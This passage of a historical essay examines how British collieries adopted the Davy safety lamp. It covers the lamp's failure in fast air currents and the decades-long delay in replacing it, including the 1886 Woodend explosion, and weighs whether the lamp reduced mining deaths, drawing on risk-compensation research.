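Felling colliery exploded twice more after the lamp's invention. The first explosion, in 1821, killed six people. Galloway took his account of it from a contemporary list that gives little beyond the year and the number of dead, and he did not record what lights the men were using. The cause may have been a failure to adopt the lamp, a failure of the lamp, or something unrelated to lighting, so the explosion doesn't show whether the colliery was slow to adopt the lamp.

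Much more evidence survives about the explosion of 22 June 1847, which also killed six. The viewer, Thomas Foster, said that the colliery used Davy lamps throughout and that every man had written instructions for them. About 60,000 cubic feet of air went down the shaft each minute. One survivor had noticed from his safety lamp that the air had changed and told the man in charge of the pit, who went to investigate and died the next day.

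Foster traced the explosion to the boiler fire of an underground engine that hauled coal. The engineman had put on fresh coal and lowered the damper, the plate that controlled the draught, before he went off shift. Foster thought the damper had closed completely, so that the coal gave off gas without burning properly until the gas exploded. The engineman said he had left the damper open about an inch and three-quarters. Four viewers from other pits agreed with Foster. The jury returned a verdict of accidental death and recommended a pin to stop the damper from closing too far.

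All five viewers belonged to the same profession and may have been reluctant to criticize a colliery's management. But if they were right, the 1847 explosion happened in a mine that had fully adopted the safety lamp, and a lamp could not have prevented it.

### Coalfields with less gas

Outside the north-east, many pits could reasonably use candles. According to Galloway's summary, witnesses told the Select Committee of 1835 that the amount of firedamp differed greatly between coalfields. Warwickshire, Somerset and the Forest of Dean had little or none, and Derbyshire and Leicestershire had comparatively little. In South Wales most of the coal still came from shallow workings, where gas was neither plentiful nor dangerous, and there had been few explosions. A candle gave more light than a safety lamp, so an owner in these districts who kept using candles was not necessarily neglecting his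 men.

Shallow pits were not always free of gas, however. One pit in North Staffordshire, only 63 feet deep, had struck a blower (a jet of firedamp). A pit that was safe for candles in 1816 could also become dangerous as it went deeper. Witnesses in 1835 said that many Lancashire mines around Wigan, Newton and Ashton were becoming explosive. For such a mine, the delay in adopting the lamp starts when its owner could have known about the gas. If a pit first met firedamp in 1833 and was still using candles in 1835, its owner was at most two years late, even though the lamp had existed for nineteen years.

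The committee's strongest evidence of delay was its conclusion, quoted by Boyd, that owners ought to make the men use lamps in some mines "now lighted by the ordinary means", which meant candles. Those owners had presumably had years to learn about the lamp. Boyd also records the committee's finding that some districts were prejudiced against the lamp because it gave less light, not because anyone doubted its safety. But the passage doesn't name or count the mines, and the committee's information was patchy. Many counties sent no returns of deaths when it asked the coal districts for them.

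Lancashire is the most likely place to find such mines. Carleton Tufnell, a factory commissioner who looked into the county's collieries in 1833, heard that explosions were frequent and that some workings were hot enough to melt candles. Miners there were therefore using candles, although Boyd's summary does not show whether any pit had both candles and explosions. The Oldham leaflet shows that colliers there had safety lamps by about 1840.

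Witnesses in 1835 described the mines of Yorkshire's West Riding as only very slightly explosive, with some trouble around Leeds, Wakefield and Bradford. Staffordshire had a little gas in the south and one or two gassy seams in the north. Colliers there still used candles around 1840. An apprentice who had run away from a violent master told a royal commission that he survived for a long time by eating candles the colliers had left in the pits overnight. The evidence for the two counties doesn't include a date for the first regular use of safety lamps.

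Scotland's record for the early years is no better. Some Scottish miners later used an enlarged version of the lamp called the Scotch Davy. According to the Science Museum Group's *Miner's 'Scotch Davy' safety oil lamp, about 1880*, the lamp's large internal volume made it unsafe, and collieries abandoned it rapidly after an explosion at Blantyre killed at least 207 miners in October 1877. Scottish pits evidently had lamps by 1877, though some used this unsafe design.

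### What the 1868 figures count

The best-known national figures are from much later. Murray and Silvestre report in *Small-scale technologies and European coal mine safety, 1850–1900* that in 1868 about 60 per cent of the safety lamps in use in Great Britain were Davy lamps, 30 per cent Stephenson lamps and 10 per cent Clanny lamps.

These shares of safety lamps show that the early designs still dominated half a century later, which is relevant to how quickly collieries replaced lamps that failed in moving air. They do not show how many safety lamps were in use or how many miners worked by candle. They also do not show whether a lamp belonged to a hewer or to a fireman who tested for gas, or whether its user kept it closed.

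The names can also mislead readers, because the Clanny lamps of 1868 had a different design from the bellows-driven device of 1813. Galloway notes that both Clanny and Stephenson later adopted Davy's wire gauze, so the three types had more in common than a reader might think from the percentages.

The table sets out the dated evidence by region.

| Region | Firedamp | Dated evidence of lighting | Main gap |
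|---|---|---|---|
| Northumberland and Durham | Heavy in many pits | Daily use in Buddle's gassy collieries by the end of February 1816; lamps and candles together at Lumley in 1827; lamps throughout Felling in 1847 | Share of miners with lamps; lighting at Felling in 1821 |
| Whitehaven | Heavy | Lamps from February 1816, mainly in leading workings and trial drifts | Date of wider use |
| North Wales | Heavy near the Dee estuary | Trial at Plas Issa, probably in 1816; lamp rules in force at some pits by the 1860s | Whether Plas Issa kept its lamps; how they spread to other pits |
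| Lancashire | Increasing by 1835 | Candles in some pits in 1833; lamps in the Oldham district by about 1840 | Whether the gassy pits were those using candles |
| Yorkshire, West Riding | Slight in 1835 | None for first use | When gassier pits obtained lamps |
| Staffordshire | Slight in the south in 1835; one or two gassy seams in the north | Candles in some pits around 1840 | Lighting in the gassy seams |
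| South Wales | Slight in 1835, when most workings were shallow | None for first use | Whether lamps arrived as the pits deepened |
| Scotland | No survey for the early years | Scotch Davy in use until after October 1877 | Date of first use; number of pits that needed lamps |
| Britain as a whole | Varied widely | Some mines that needed lamps lacked them in 1835; shares of lamp types in 1868 | Number of gassy pits without lamps at any date |

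## The continued use of lamps that failed in moving air

In 1868, three in five safety lamps in use in Great Britain were still Davy lamps, although Davy himself had warned fifty years earlier that a strong current of explosive gas could make them fail. By then Belgium had required a safer lamp for seventeen years. Some British pits were still using unshielded Davy lamps in 1886. This episode has as strong a claim as any in the history of the lamps to be a real delay, because the defect and several remedies had been in print for decades. How long the delay lasted depends on when owners could have known of the danger and whether they could have bought a better lamp.

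### How a current defeats the gauze

Wire gauze stops a flame by cooling it, so it works only while the wire stays cool enough. An air current heats the wire by bringing more gas into the lamp to burn and pressing the flame against one side of the gauze. As the wire gets hotter, it cools the escaping gas less, until that gas can ignite the firedamp outside. A fast current can also drive the flame through the mesh.

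Davy tested the effect of heat with a jet of burning firedamp five feet long in a strong crosswind. An ordinary single-gauze lamp became red hot as it moved slowly through the jet, but the explosion did not pass through the gauze. When he fixed the lamp at the hottest point, the iron wire began to burn with sparks and the explosion passed through. Double-gauze lamps contained the explosion, as did single-gauze lamps with slips of tin-plate to block the current. Davy recommended both remedies in his book, along with a half-cylinder of glass or mica inside the gauze.

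According to Thomas, Davy put the danger point at six to seven feet a second. Six feet a second is only about four miles an hour, and a miner who carried his lamp at three miles an hour into a current of two feet a second would exceed it.

Better ventilation made such currents common. In 1887 Binns summarized the findings of a British Royal Commission for New Zealand readers in *Report on Accidents in Mines (Abstract of)*. He wrote that air in mines seldom moved faster than five feet a second in Davy's day, and that the Davy, Clanny and Stephenson lamps were all safe at that speed. By the 1880s some British mines had currents of 30 to 35 feet a second.

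Steam-driven fans were part of the reason. Galloway dates their regular use in British collieries from 1849, and the number in eastern Scotland rose from one in 1873 to more than ninety in 1879. The largest moved over 200,000 cubic feet of air a minute, which would travel at 33 feet a second through a single passage ten feet square.

The extra air made a mine safer in most respects because it diluted the gas. But if a sudden outburst of firedamp made the fast-moving air explosive, an unshielded lamp could fail when the miners depended on it. An owner who installed a fan could therefore make a previously adequate lamp dangerous.

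### Warnings from Davy to the 1860s

Shortly after inventing the lamp, Davy demonstrated the danger at one of Lord Durham's collieries. The party fitted a hose to a pipe that brought gas up from a blower, and Buddle held a lamp in the jet. He told the Select Committee of 1835 that the gauze became red hot and let through a flame as long as the engine-house was wide, which burnt the nap off his greatcoat. Davy warned the onlookers not to use the lamp in such a jet without a shield if they could avoid it. He discussed the danger at length in a paper of January 1817 and in his book the next year.

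Many people who needed the warning never received it. In May 1833 an explosion at Springwell, in County Durham, killed 47 miners. That September, *George Upton and John Roberts to Faraday* complained of a long-standing belief that a sound Davy lamp was safe however much firedamp surrounded it. Upton and Roberts said experiments had disproved this and pressed Faraday to confirm or deny the result. By 1835 they had a lamp of their own, so they were not disinterested, but they were right that a sound Davy lamp was not always safe in firedamp.

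Some mining engineers first learned at the 1835 inquiry that the lamp needed a shield in a current. The Spectator's 1843 review, *Report of the South Shields Committee on Accidents in Coal-Mines*, quotes a witness who had spent much of his time in mines: "I never heard it, until Mr. Buddle stated it in this room". Buddle still defended the lamp. He said that his collieries had used 1,000 to 1,500 of them daily over twenty years and that he knew of no explosion caused by one. But his men sheltered their lamps in dangerous currents, so his record is little evidence of how safe the lamp was without shelter.

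In June 1839 an explosion at the St Hilda pit in South Shields killed about fifty people. Local gentlemen formed the South Shields Committee, which spent three years interviewing pitmen and viewers, writing to scientists and trying lamps underground. In its 1843 report, the committee condemned the Davy lamp without a complete shield as highly dangerous. It preferred Clanny or Mueseler-type lamps, which had glass around the flame and took in air from above it.

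An owner who read the report would have learned of the defect and a better design. He would also have read that no lamp deserved complete trust and that ventilation mattered far more. That was reasonable advice, but an owner who kept his old lamps and improved his ventilation could make the lamps less safe by speeding up the air. The Committee particularly liked the idea of ventilating mines with jets of high-pressure steam. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, a peer citing the report in 1849 said that the jets swept the galleries "almost with the violence of a hurricane".

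Government advisers were less worried about the lamps. In 1846 the geologist Henry De la Beche and the chemist Lyon Playfair acknowledged that safety lamps might fail in unusual circumstances, but they thought experience had shown the lamps to be useful enough for the law to require them in gassy mines.

Later in the century the North of England Institute of Mining and Mechanical Engineers published trials of British, Belgian and German lamps, so northern colliery viewers could easily learn about the alternatives. In May 1866 The Engineer, a trade journal, counted more than twenty kinds of safety lamp in a London museum and judged most of them safer and brighter than the Davy. It added that colliery owners had given little encouragement to the people improving the lamps.

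### Three ways to protect the flame

The Belgian engineer Mathieu-Louis Mueseler put a thick glass cylinder around the flame, with the gauze above the glass. Air entered through the gauze, passed down through a horizontal gauze ring and reached the wick from above, while the burnt gas left through a central chimney. The glass kept air currents off the flame. If firedamp caught fire inside, burnt gas collected at the bottom of the lamp and put the flame out.

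The Mueseler lamp reportedly gave as much light as two Davys, but it was heavier, its glass could crack, and it went out if it was tilted or met a rising current of air. Murray and Silvestre note that a miner whose lamp went out might have to walk as far as three miles to have it relit, or risk relighting it where there might be gas.

Sources disagree about the Mueseler lamp's date, but 1840 is almost certainly right. The Mining Institute's *Miners safety lamps* (2016) gives that year for its exhibition in Belgium, and *The Engineer* says Mueseler had developed it by then. Wakefield Historical Society's *The Flame Safety Lamp* (2020), a report of a museum talk, gives 1740, which must be a misprint because the talk treats the lamp as an improvement on the Davy.

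An apparently cheaper solution was to put an unmodified Davy lamp in a metal case with a glass window. The case extended Davy's idea of a screen to every side of the gauze. Miners called this the tin-can lamp, and Galloway reported in 1882 that the Durham collieries used it extensively. The case did not improve the Davy's poor light, and in very fast air currents the lamp's safety depended on careful design.

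Jean-Baptiste Marsaut, the chief engineer of a French coal company, modified Clanny's later lamp, which had glass below and gauze above. He replaced its single gauze with two or three and enclosed them in a metal cover, or bonnet. The Mining Institute dates his design to the 1870s. The Pitt Rivers Museum dates its Marsaut lamp to after 1882, which is consistent with the design taking some years to spread.

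The bonnet hid the gauzes, so a miner who received a locked lamp could not check that they were all there. Marsaut also discovered a danger in still air. A miner who raised certain lamps into a pocket of gas and quickly lowered them could fill them with an explosive mixture. An explosion inside the lamp could then force hot gas out too fast for the gauze to cool it.

### Belgium's single lamp and Britain's many

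A Belgian commission examined lamps from 1836 to 1841 and approved three. In 1851 the government required the Mueseler lamp. Binns writes that it was the legal lamp for gassy mines and that makers could hardly depart from its exact form and dimensions.

British owners could buy whatever lamp they liked, and according to the 1868 figures, few of them bought the Mueseler. Makers who supplied Mueselers in Britain changed the proportions, in particular by moving the mouth of the chimney further from the flame. This made the lamp less likely to go out by accident but much less safe. British miners who used a Mueseler could therefore have much less protection than Belgian miners had.

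Like Britain, France was slow to replace the Davy lamp. French miners used it almost exclusively into the 1860s, according to Murray and Silvestre, and France did not require a Mueseler with a bonnet in gassy mines until 1876. Belgium may have been unusually quick, but its example shows that a coal industry could equip itself with a better lamp by the middle of the century.

### The Royal Commission's tests

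In 1879 the British government appointed a Royal Commission on Accidents in Mines. The Commission tested lamps in a wooden box twenty feet long, with windows in the sides. A steam jet drew an explosive mixture through the box at whatever speed the experimenters chose. They could tilt the lamp or add screens so that the current struck it at an angle.

In 1880, before the trials were complete, the chairman wrote to the Home Secretary that using an ordinary Davy lamp without a shield in an explosive current faster than six feet a second carried a risk of accident "almost amounting to certainty". The Clanny lamp was almost as dangerous. By 1882 the Commission had published a preliminary report praising the tin-can lamp.

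The Commission's final report did not appear until 1886. Hansard records a minister telling the Commons in March 1885 that the Commission still had lamp experiments to make, and an MP asking in February 1886 why no report had appeared. The Commission tested more than 250 lamps in all. The table gives results from Binns's summary, with speeds converted to feet per second.

| Lamp | Behaviour in an explosive current |
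|---|---|
| Ordinary Davy | Generally protected for no more than a few seconds at 6.7 |
| Ordinary Clanny | Almost certain to ignite the gas at 10 |
| Clanny with a bonnet | Appeared safe at 25 and even 32; exploded the gas at 48 |
| Davy in a complete case | Apparently safe up to 33 |
| Belgian Mueseler, no bonnet | Safe upright, with a normal flame, in a horizontal current of any speed tried; failed in some slanting currents |
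| Marsaut with three gauzes | No explosion at any speed the Commission could produce |

The Commission recommended the Marsaut, the Mueseler with a bonnet, and two British designs by Gray and Evan Thomas. One of the worst lamps it tried was a Scotch Davy from Blantyre, the colliery that had exploded in 1877. Science Museum Group's *Safety lamp*, the catalogue entry for that lamp, records that it exploded the gas after 14 seconds in a current of 6.7 feet a second. The Group's entry for a shielded Davy, also titled *Safety lamp*, states that many mines were still using the older Davy and Stephenson types.

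### Woodend, August 1886

Woodend, also called Bedford Colliery, was a gassy pit at Leigh in Lancashire. Its owner sank it in 1884, four years after the chairman's letter and at least two years after the preliminary report, yet the men generally worked with Davy lamps. On 13 August 1886 an explosion there killed 38 of them.

The inquest heard that a breaking roof had released firedamp where John Woolley was removing pit props. The flame in his lamp turned blue, a sign of gas, but work continued. A few minutes later the gas caught fire inside another miner's lamp. The miner shook the lamp and tried to blow it out, and the flame passed through the gauze. He should have lowered the lamp to the floor and carried it steadily into fresh air.

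The miner therefore created the air current that made this lamp fail, by shaking the lamp and blowing on it. Shaking a lamp drives air through the gauze much as a draught does, so Woodend shows the Davy lamp's weakness in moving air, though it does not show what a fan could do to one. A case around the gauze would probably have helped.

Ten days after the explosion, Thomas Burt, the MP for Morpeth, raised it in the Commons. He quoted the 1880 letter and asked what the government would do to get owners to provide "real safety lamps". According to Hansard, the Home Secretary, Henry Matthews, replied that he was quite aware of the Commission's conclusions. He would not prescribe a particular lamp because Parliament had yet to consider a bill on lamp construction, and if Parliament disagreed with his choice, owners would have wasted their money. He promised a circular to owners and said inspectors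 would insist on the removal of lamps wherever conditions made them dangerous.

Matthews confirmed in September that the circular did not name any lamp. According to Hansard, he also said that the inspectors saw no need for the permanent government service that the Commission had suggested for testing lamps. General rules for lamps came only with an Act of 1887.

Woodend changed its lamps much faster. Matthews told Burt on 23 August that the pit was back at work with the "Marshall" lamp, probably a mistake for the Marsaut. The owners bought 150 Marsaut lamps and 50 Clannys with bonnets after the explosion. If they could get suitable lamps into use within ten days, difficulty in obtaining them can hardly explain why they had not switched earlier.

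### Did owners have anything better to buy?

Owners who kept the Davy could argue that nobody had settled what should replace it. In tests, many of the 250 lamps failed in explosive currents faster than about 17 feet a second. All those that passed had glass that could break, and many gave little light, went out too easily or were too complicated for ordinary use. An owner who had bought plain Mueselers in 1851 would have learned thirty years later that they were unsafe in some slanting currents.

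Official advice had also been wrong before. The 1835 committee strongly recommended Upton and Roberts's lamp, but five years later no northern mine had adopted it. The South Shields Committee tried the lamp underground and found that it went out when carried at a walking pace and that its glass became smoky. The Committee feared that miners struggling with it would try something even more dangerous. Northern owners were probably right to refuse the lamp, and their refusal does not count as delay, because miners could not work with it.

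Galloway's further defence is that few explosions could be traced to safety lamps. Owners could reasonably have inferred that the defect seldom mattered. But an explosion often killed the people who could have said what a lamp had done. The danger was also growing as fans spread and the air moved faster, so the lamps' good record in slower air was poor evidence that they would remain safe.

These arguments may excuse an owner for hesitating between the new lamps, but they are a much weaker defence of the unshielded Davy. The Mueseler failed when it was tilted or when the air struck it at an awkward angle, whereas the Davy failed upright in an ordinary current. An owner who distrusted every new design could still have enclosed the lamps he already had. Davy had recommended partial screens by 1818, and the South Shields Committee had written about a complete shield in 1843. Binns reports that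 the Commission found a case alone moved the Davy from among the most dangerous lamps to among the safest.

### How long the delay lasted

The table counts the delay up to August 1886. Some pits still had not changed by then, so their figures are minimums. The table also allows a year for preparation, though Woodend's quick change suggests that less time was needed.

| Starting date | What owners could know or obtain | Delay after a year's preparation |
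|---|---|---|
| 1818, Davy's book | The danger, and partial screens against it | 67 years |
| 1835, Select Committee | Public evidence that the lamp needed a shield | 50 years |
| 1843, South Shields report | The case for a complete shield or a Mueseler-type lamp | 42 years |
| 1851, Belgian requirement | A better lamp in compulsory use abroad | 34 years |
| 1882, preliminary report known | Official tests, and shielded Davys widely used in Durham | 3 years |

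Counting the delay from 1843 or 1851 is easier to defend than counting from 1818 or 1882, and gives roughly 34 to 42 years. Few mines had fast air currents in 1818 and the warning had not spread, so starting then would be unfair to most owners. A start in 1882 would be too lenient, because it would excuse everyone from acting until a government body had measured the danger.

Those figures show how long the industry as a whole kept using the lamp, but few individual owners were necessarily that late. A colliery's own delay could not begin until it had both gas and air moving fast enough to make its lamps fail. If a pit installed a fan in 1876 and kept unshielded Davys until 1886, its owner was nine years late, allowing a year for preparation. Woodend had existed for only about two years. A defective lamp could remain in use for four decades partly because new pits, and newly ventilated ones,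 kept starting with it.

The number of pits involved is unknown because the 1868 figures do not separate shielded Davys from unshielded ones or record how fast the air moved where men used them. A Davy was still a reasonable lamp in slow-moving air, and some of the three in five were surely used there.

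## Whether the lamps reduced deaths

In 1829 a House of Lords committee asked John Buddle whether the Davy lamp had much reduced accidents from explosions. He believed it had, but added that over the previous 34 years, "scarcely one half" of them with the lamp, the loss of life had been "nearly about the same". Both statements can be true, because the lamp changed which mines people worked as well as how safely they worked them. In the north-east, explosions probably came to kill fewer people per ton of coal and per person employed, although the total did not fall. The common claim that the lamp made mining deadlier is based on total deaths.

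### Buddle's explanation

In *Evidence of J. Buddle before the Select Committee*, Buddle said that the lamp let owners work mines that "we could not have possibly worked without it". These mines were more dangerous than the old ones, so the risk had increased "in a very great degree". Without the lamp, reopened collieries that produced some of the best coal would also have stayed closed.

Fifty years later, Boyd wrote that Buddle had told the Lords that more people had died since the lamp was introduced than in a corresponding period before it. In the printed answer, Buddle said that the loss was about the same. Boyd also wrote that Buddle blamed deeper and larger mines and the removal of pillars, the blocks of coal left standing to hold up the roof.

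Buddle was an early supporter of the lamp and had reason to defend it, so his admission that deaths had not fallen is more credible than his explanation of why they had not. He gave no death figures. He estimated that the collieries of the Tyne and Wear employed about 21,000 people in 1829, but without a matching figure for the 1790s, his answer does not show how the death rate changed.

### The count of 1835

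According to Boyd, the Select Committee of 1835 counted 447 deaths in the eighteen years before the lamp and 538 in the eighteen years after, a rise of a fifth. The committee attributed the increase to higher output, larger workings and the opening of gassier seams.

Other writers blamed the lamp or its users. In 1853 Scientific American's *English Mine Explosions* said that explosions had "greatly increased" since the lamp's introduction, but gave no figures for the years before it. It blamed careless colliers who let the gauze clog, and described a pit where some men treated a single lamp as a charm against firedamp while others burned candles. The article had come from a British magazine by way of an American one. Its claim that explosions killed 900 people in 21 weeks of 1852 is hard to believe. A later article in Charles Dickens's magazine *All the Year Round* put the annual toll from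 explosions at 248, or about 100 in 21 weeks.

The committee's count is better evidence, but it has serious weaknesses because the committee had only patchy returns of deaths and its estimates are inconsistent. It put the deaths in the twenty-five years before 1835 at 954. If 538 of those people died after the lamp was introduced, the other 416 died between about 1810 and 1816. Only 31 of the 447 pre-lamp deaths would then fall before 1810, yet explosions at Hebburn and Oxclose killed 73 people in 1805 alone. The estimates must cover different areas or different kinds of accident.

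Record-keeping also improved just before the lamp appeared. Boyd writes that inquests on colliery deaths had not been usual and that owners had stifled inquiry. The Sunderland Society complained to the magistrates, a judge raised the matter at the Newcastle Assizes in 1814, and inquests became frequent. If the committee's figure for the earlier period left out 91 deaths, or about one in six, deaths did not increase.

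Chance could also explain the difference, because a single explosion could kill dozens of people. The explosion at Felling in May 1812 killed 92, one more than the entire increase of 91. If explosions happen independently, the standard error of the difference between two totals is roughly the square root of the sum of each explosion's squared death toll. Seven north-eastern explosions from the two periods killed 35, 38, 92 and 23 people before the lamp and 38, 52 and 47 after it. Those seven alone give a standard error of about 134, so an increase of 91 is weak evidence that anything had changed.

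### Deaths, tons and people

Even if the total number of deaths did rise, mining may have become safer. Suppose explosions kill 50 people a year in a coalfield that produces 5 million tons of coal, which is 10 deaths per million tons. If output doubles and explosions still kill 50 people a year, the rate falls to 5. But the risk to each miner falls only if the coalfield employs more miners to dig the extra coal.

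| Case | Deaths a year | Output, million tons | People employed | Deaths per million tons | Deaths per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 5 | 20,000 | 10 | 25 |
| Workforce doubles | 50 | 10 | 40,000 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Same workforce digs twice as much | 50 | 10 | 20,000 | 5 | 25 |
| Deaths rise faster than the workforce | 60 | 10 | 22,000 | 6 | 27 |

In the last case, deaths have risen by a fifth and each miner is in slightly more danger, but deaths per ton have fallen by 40 per cent. Someone could truthfully cite any of these figures. Deaths per person employed are the best guide to a miner's danger, while deaths per ton measure how many lives were lost in producing a given amount of coal.

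The committee's figures give a similar result when set against output. Deaths rose by a fifth, but output probably rose by more. Boyd gives British output as 10 million tons in 1800 and 15 million in 1816, growth of about 2.5 per cent a year. At that pace, output over the eighteen years after the lamp would have been 58 per cent higher than over the eighteen years before, and deaths per ton would have fallen by about a quarter. The north-east grew more slowly than the country, since its share of output fell from about 30 per cent around 1800 to 22 per cent between 1830 and 1850. Allowing for this reduces the fall in deaths per ton to about an eighth. The calculation depends on the accuracy of the committee's count, but it shows that ordinary growth in output could outweigh the reported rise in deaths.

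James describes a much sharper improvement. In the north-east, deaths per million tons rose steeply until 1815, fell just as steeply afterwards and then declined gradually, except in 1844, when an explosion at Haswell colliery in County Durham killed 95 men and boys. The steep fall came as the gassy collieries were taking up the lamp, which suggests that the lamp helped. But people had gone looking for a safe light because the preceding years were exceptionally bad, and after such a run some improvement was likely even without the lamp.

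In 1968 the historian P. E. H. Hair published estimates of the death rate among north-eastern colliery workers in 1813 and 1842, which come closer to measuring the danger to each miner. They indicate that the north-east, the most dangerous coalfield for explosions, also improved most in the first half of the century, because its collieries controlled gas better. Hair thought that all the gassier coalfields had probably improved to some extent, but that the others might have improved little or not at all. His estimates are the best evidence that mining in the north-east became safer for each miner, but they don't separate the effect of lamps from that of ventilation, which collieries also used to control gas.

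A comparison between districts supports Hair's view of the north-east. According to the article in Dickens's magazine, the great northern district had only 21 of the 248 annual deaths from explosions, despite its exceptional risk from firedamp. James estimates that the north-east produced more than a fifth of British coal in the middle of the century. If the two areas were roughly the same, explosions there killed about a third as many people per ton as elsewhere. The article credited greater care in the north, which could include ventilation and discipline as well as lamps.

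### How one lamp could both save and cost lives

In pits already at work, the lamp replaced candles and steel mills near gas, which should have prevented explosions, but its dim light may have caused other accidents. The Engineer's *May 1866 lighting the way for mine safety* records that the journal thought most accidents were falls of the pit wall and that poor light made them more likely. Buddle had already written in 1813 that ordinary accidents in his district did more harm than explosions. Nobody measured whether the lamp's poor light increased deaths from falls. If explosions caused a quarter of all deaths and falls caused half, a lamp that halved deaths from explosions but increased deaths from falls by a quarter would save no lives overall.

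With the lamp, miners also worked in gassier places. The owners of Wallsend kept working the Bensham seam after the explosion of 1821. In June 1835, while the Select Committee was sitting, another explosion there killed 102 people. Buddle told the inquest that the seam was dangerous and needed the utmost care. Its owners could work it only with the Davy lamp. The coroner told the jury that it was not their job to decide whether the owners should have kept working it. If the committee's count of 538 deaths left out this explosion, including it would raise the increase in deaths since the lamp from 20 to 43 per cent.

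An earlier accident at Wallsend shows that people with lamps were prepared to work in air where nobody could have worked by candlelight. Shropshire Caving and Mining Club's *Old News items* reproduces a newspaper report from August 1818 about two men and two boys working in an explosive mixture. One man put out his lamp while trimming it and sent a boy to relight it at a fixed light in a safe part of the mine. The boy fell while hurrying back, and the explosion that followed killed four. The newspaper called this the only explosion known to have started at a Davy lamp, which is hard to reconcile with Buddle's statement in 1835 that he knew of none in his collieries.

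Owners may also have neglected ventilation because they trusted the lamp, as a parliamentary committee concluded in 1852. Buddle's practice is evidence against this, at least for the best-run pits, though he was hardly a typical manager. Boyd reports that in 1813 Buddle's standard current of air for a gassy colliery was 5,400 to 7,200 cubic feet a minute. By 1829 he thought one of his collieries needed 18,000. But the workings had also grown, so the men at the coal face may not have received much more air.

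The South Shields Committee found that ventilation in the north-east's collieries was generally deficient, but this does not show that the lamp was responsible, because ventilation had also failed before 1815. To show that the lamp made ventilation worse, we would need evidence that collieries reduced their air supply, or put off improving it, once they had lamps.

### What would have happened without the lamp

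The number of lives the lamp saved depends on what owners and miners would have done without it. Suppose 20,000 people work in a coalfield where explosions kill 25 per 10,000 each year, or 50 people. The lamp reduces the rate in these pits to 15 per 10,000, so 30 die. But it also lets owners open a gassy seam, where another 4,000 people work and the death rate is 50 per 10,000, so 20 die there. The total is still 50, much as Buddle described, although everyone in the old pits is safer.

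| Without the lamp | Deaths without it | Deaths with it | Lives saved a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seam stays closed and the 4,000 find safe work | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| The seam stays closed and the 4,000 work in the old pits | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Owners work the seam by steel mill, at 100 deaths per 10,000 | 90 | 50 | 40 |

If owners also let the ventilation of the old pits deteriorate, so that the rate there fell only to 20, there would be 60 deaths a year with the lamp. The lamp would then cause ten more deaths a year in the first case, make no difference in the second and prevent thirty in the third.

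Buddle said that the new mines could not have operated without the lamp, which suggests that their seams would otherwise have stayed closed. He did not say what their workers would have done instead. Critics who call the lamp a killer are in effect assuming that the miners would have found safer work. On this view, owners gained coal from the lamp while miners bore the extra danger. The writer Max Adams titled an article *Humphry Davy and the Murder Lamp*, but he calls the safety lamp "first and foremost a methane detector", and detecting methane could save lives even in a pit lit by candles.

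Even if the critics are right about some collieries, the lamp would still count as an effective safety device in the argument about delay. That argument requires that the same work in the same air was safer with the lamp than with a naked light. For an unshielded Davy lamp, this was true only while the air moved slowly.

### Risk compensation

Risk compensation means taking on more danger because a safety measure makes an activity safer, or makes it seem safer. The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known argument for its importance in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). He argued that drivers weigh the benefits of speed against the risk of injury. A safer car lowers that risk at any given speed, so they drive faster. Its occupants are better protected in any given crash, but there are more crashes, and some of these kill pedestrians. Peltzman concluded that in the United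 States the extra danger had almost entirely offset the added protection, so safety regulation had not reduced road deaths.

If a device would prevent *D* deaths when nobody changes their behaviour, and compensation cancels a share *c* of that benefit, then

deaths prevented = (1 − *c*)*D*

Peltzman's estimate puts *c* close to 1. If *c* is above 1, the device makes matters worse.

The geographer John Adams made a similar argument. According to Commercial Motor's *John Adams risk compensation*, he held that people tolerate a certain level of risk and return to it after any measure that doesn't change their tolerance, so potential safety benefits are "consumed as performance benefits". Buddle's reopened collieries fit this description well, with coal as the performance benefit.

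Most later evidence suggests that riskier behaviour does not fully offset the benefits of safety measures. A reanalysis of Peltzman's data found many errors, and his model failed to predict death rates from before the regulations. Studies in many fields have found that people do take more risks in response to safety measures, but that this generally cancels less than half of a measure's direct benefit. Road deaths per head in the United States fell by more than half between the 1960s and 2012, and vehicle safety standards accounted for most of the fall.

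Researchers in Canada tested the behaviour directly. When Newfoundland began enforcing a seat-belt law, belt use there rose from 16 to 77 per cent, but it hardly changed in neighbouring Nova Scotia, which had no such law. The researchers measured speed, following distance, and behaviour at amber lights and during left turns. Driving changed in much the same way in both provinces, except that Newfoundlanders drove more slowly on expressways after the law. A full offset would have required Newfoundlanders to drive more dangerously.

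A trial with taxis in Munich had the opposite result. Some of the cabs in a fleet had anti-lock brakes and the rest were otherwise identical. Over three years, the cabs with anti-lock brakes crashed slightly more often. One plausible reason for the difference is that a seat belt is useful only in a crash, whereas better brakes also let a driver go faster and brake later. The safety lamp was more like the brakes, because it let owners mine coal they could not otherwise reach. Risk compensation may therefore have been unusually large in mining.

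Unlike a speeding driver, a coal owner who reopened a seam usually did not share the danger, so his decision did not necessarily reflect how much risk the miners would have accepted. The miners made smaller choices themselves, such as whether to open a lamp or hurry through gas with it.

If Hair is right that the risk to each north-eastern miner fell, risk compensation only partly offset the lamp's benefit there. This could be true even if the number of deaths did not change, because demand for coal from cities and factories grew every year, and some of the additional mines would have opened without the lamp. Deaths in those mines count toward the total but did not result from risk compensation.

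### The better records after 1850

Systematic national records began only around the middle of the century. Murray and Silvestre report that the British death rate from explosions fell steadily from 1850 and was close to zero by the end of the 1890s. Historians have long disputed how much of this decline was due to lamps, ventilation, safer explosives or government inspection.

In data from France and Prussia, Murray and Silvestre found that deaths from explosions fell as mines installed more ventilating fans. The result held when they compared deaths with fan numbers from earlier years, to allow for owners who bought fans because of an accident. They had no comparable counts of lamps, so they could not estimate how much lamps contributed.

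The overall death rate in British mines more than halved in the two decades before 1872, yet the early lamp designs still dominated in 1868. This timing suggests that new types of lamp were not the main cause of the improvement at first, although more collieries may have been using the old lamps by then, or using them more carefully.

Outside the north-east, the evidence for the years before 1850 is too poor even for this kind of reasoning. In 1816 a newspaper correspondent predicted that the lamp and good ventilation would end explosions at Whitehaven. Firedamp killed 137 people there over the next thirty years. This can't be compared with the earlier death toll, because the correspondent called earlier accidents "comparatively few" without giving a number. A comparison would also have to account for the amount of coal mined.

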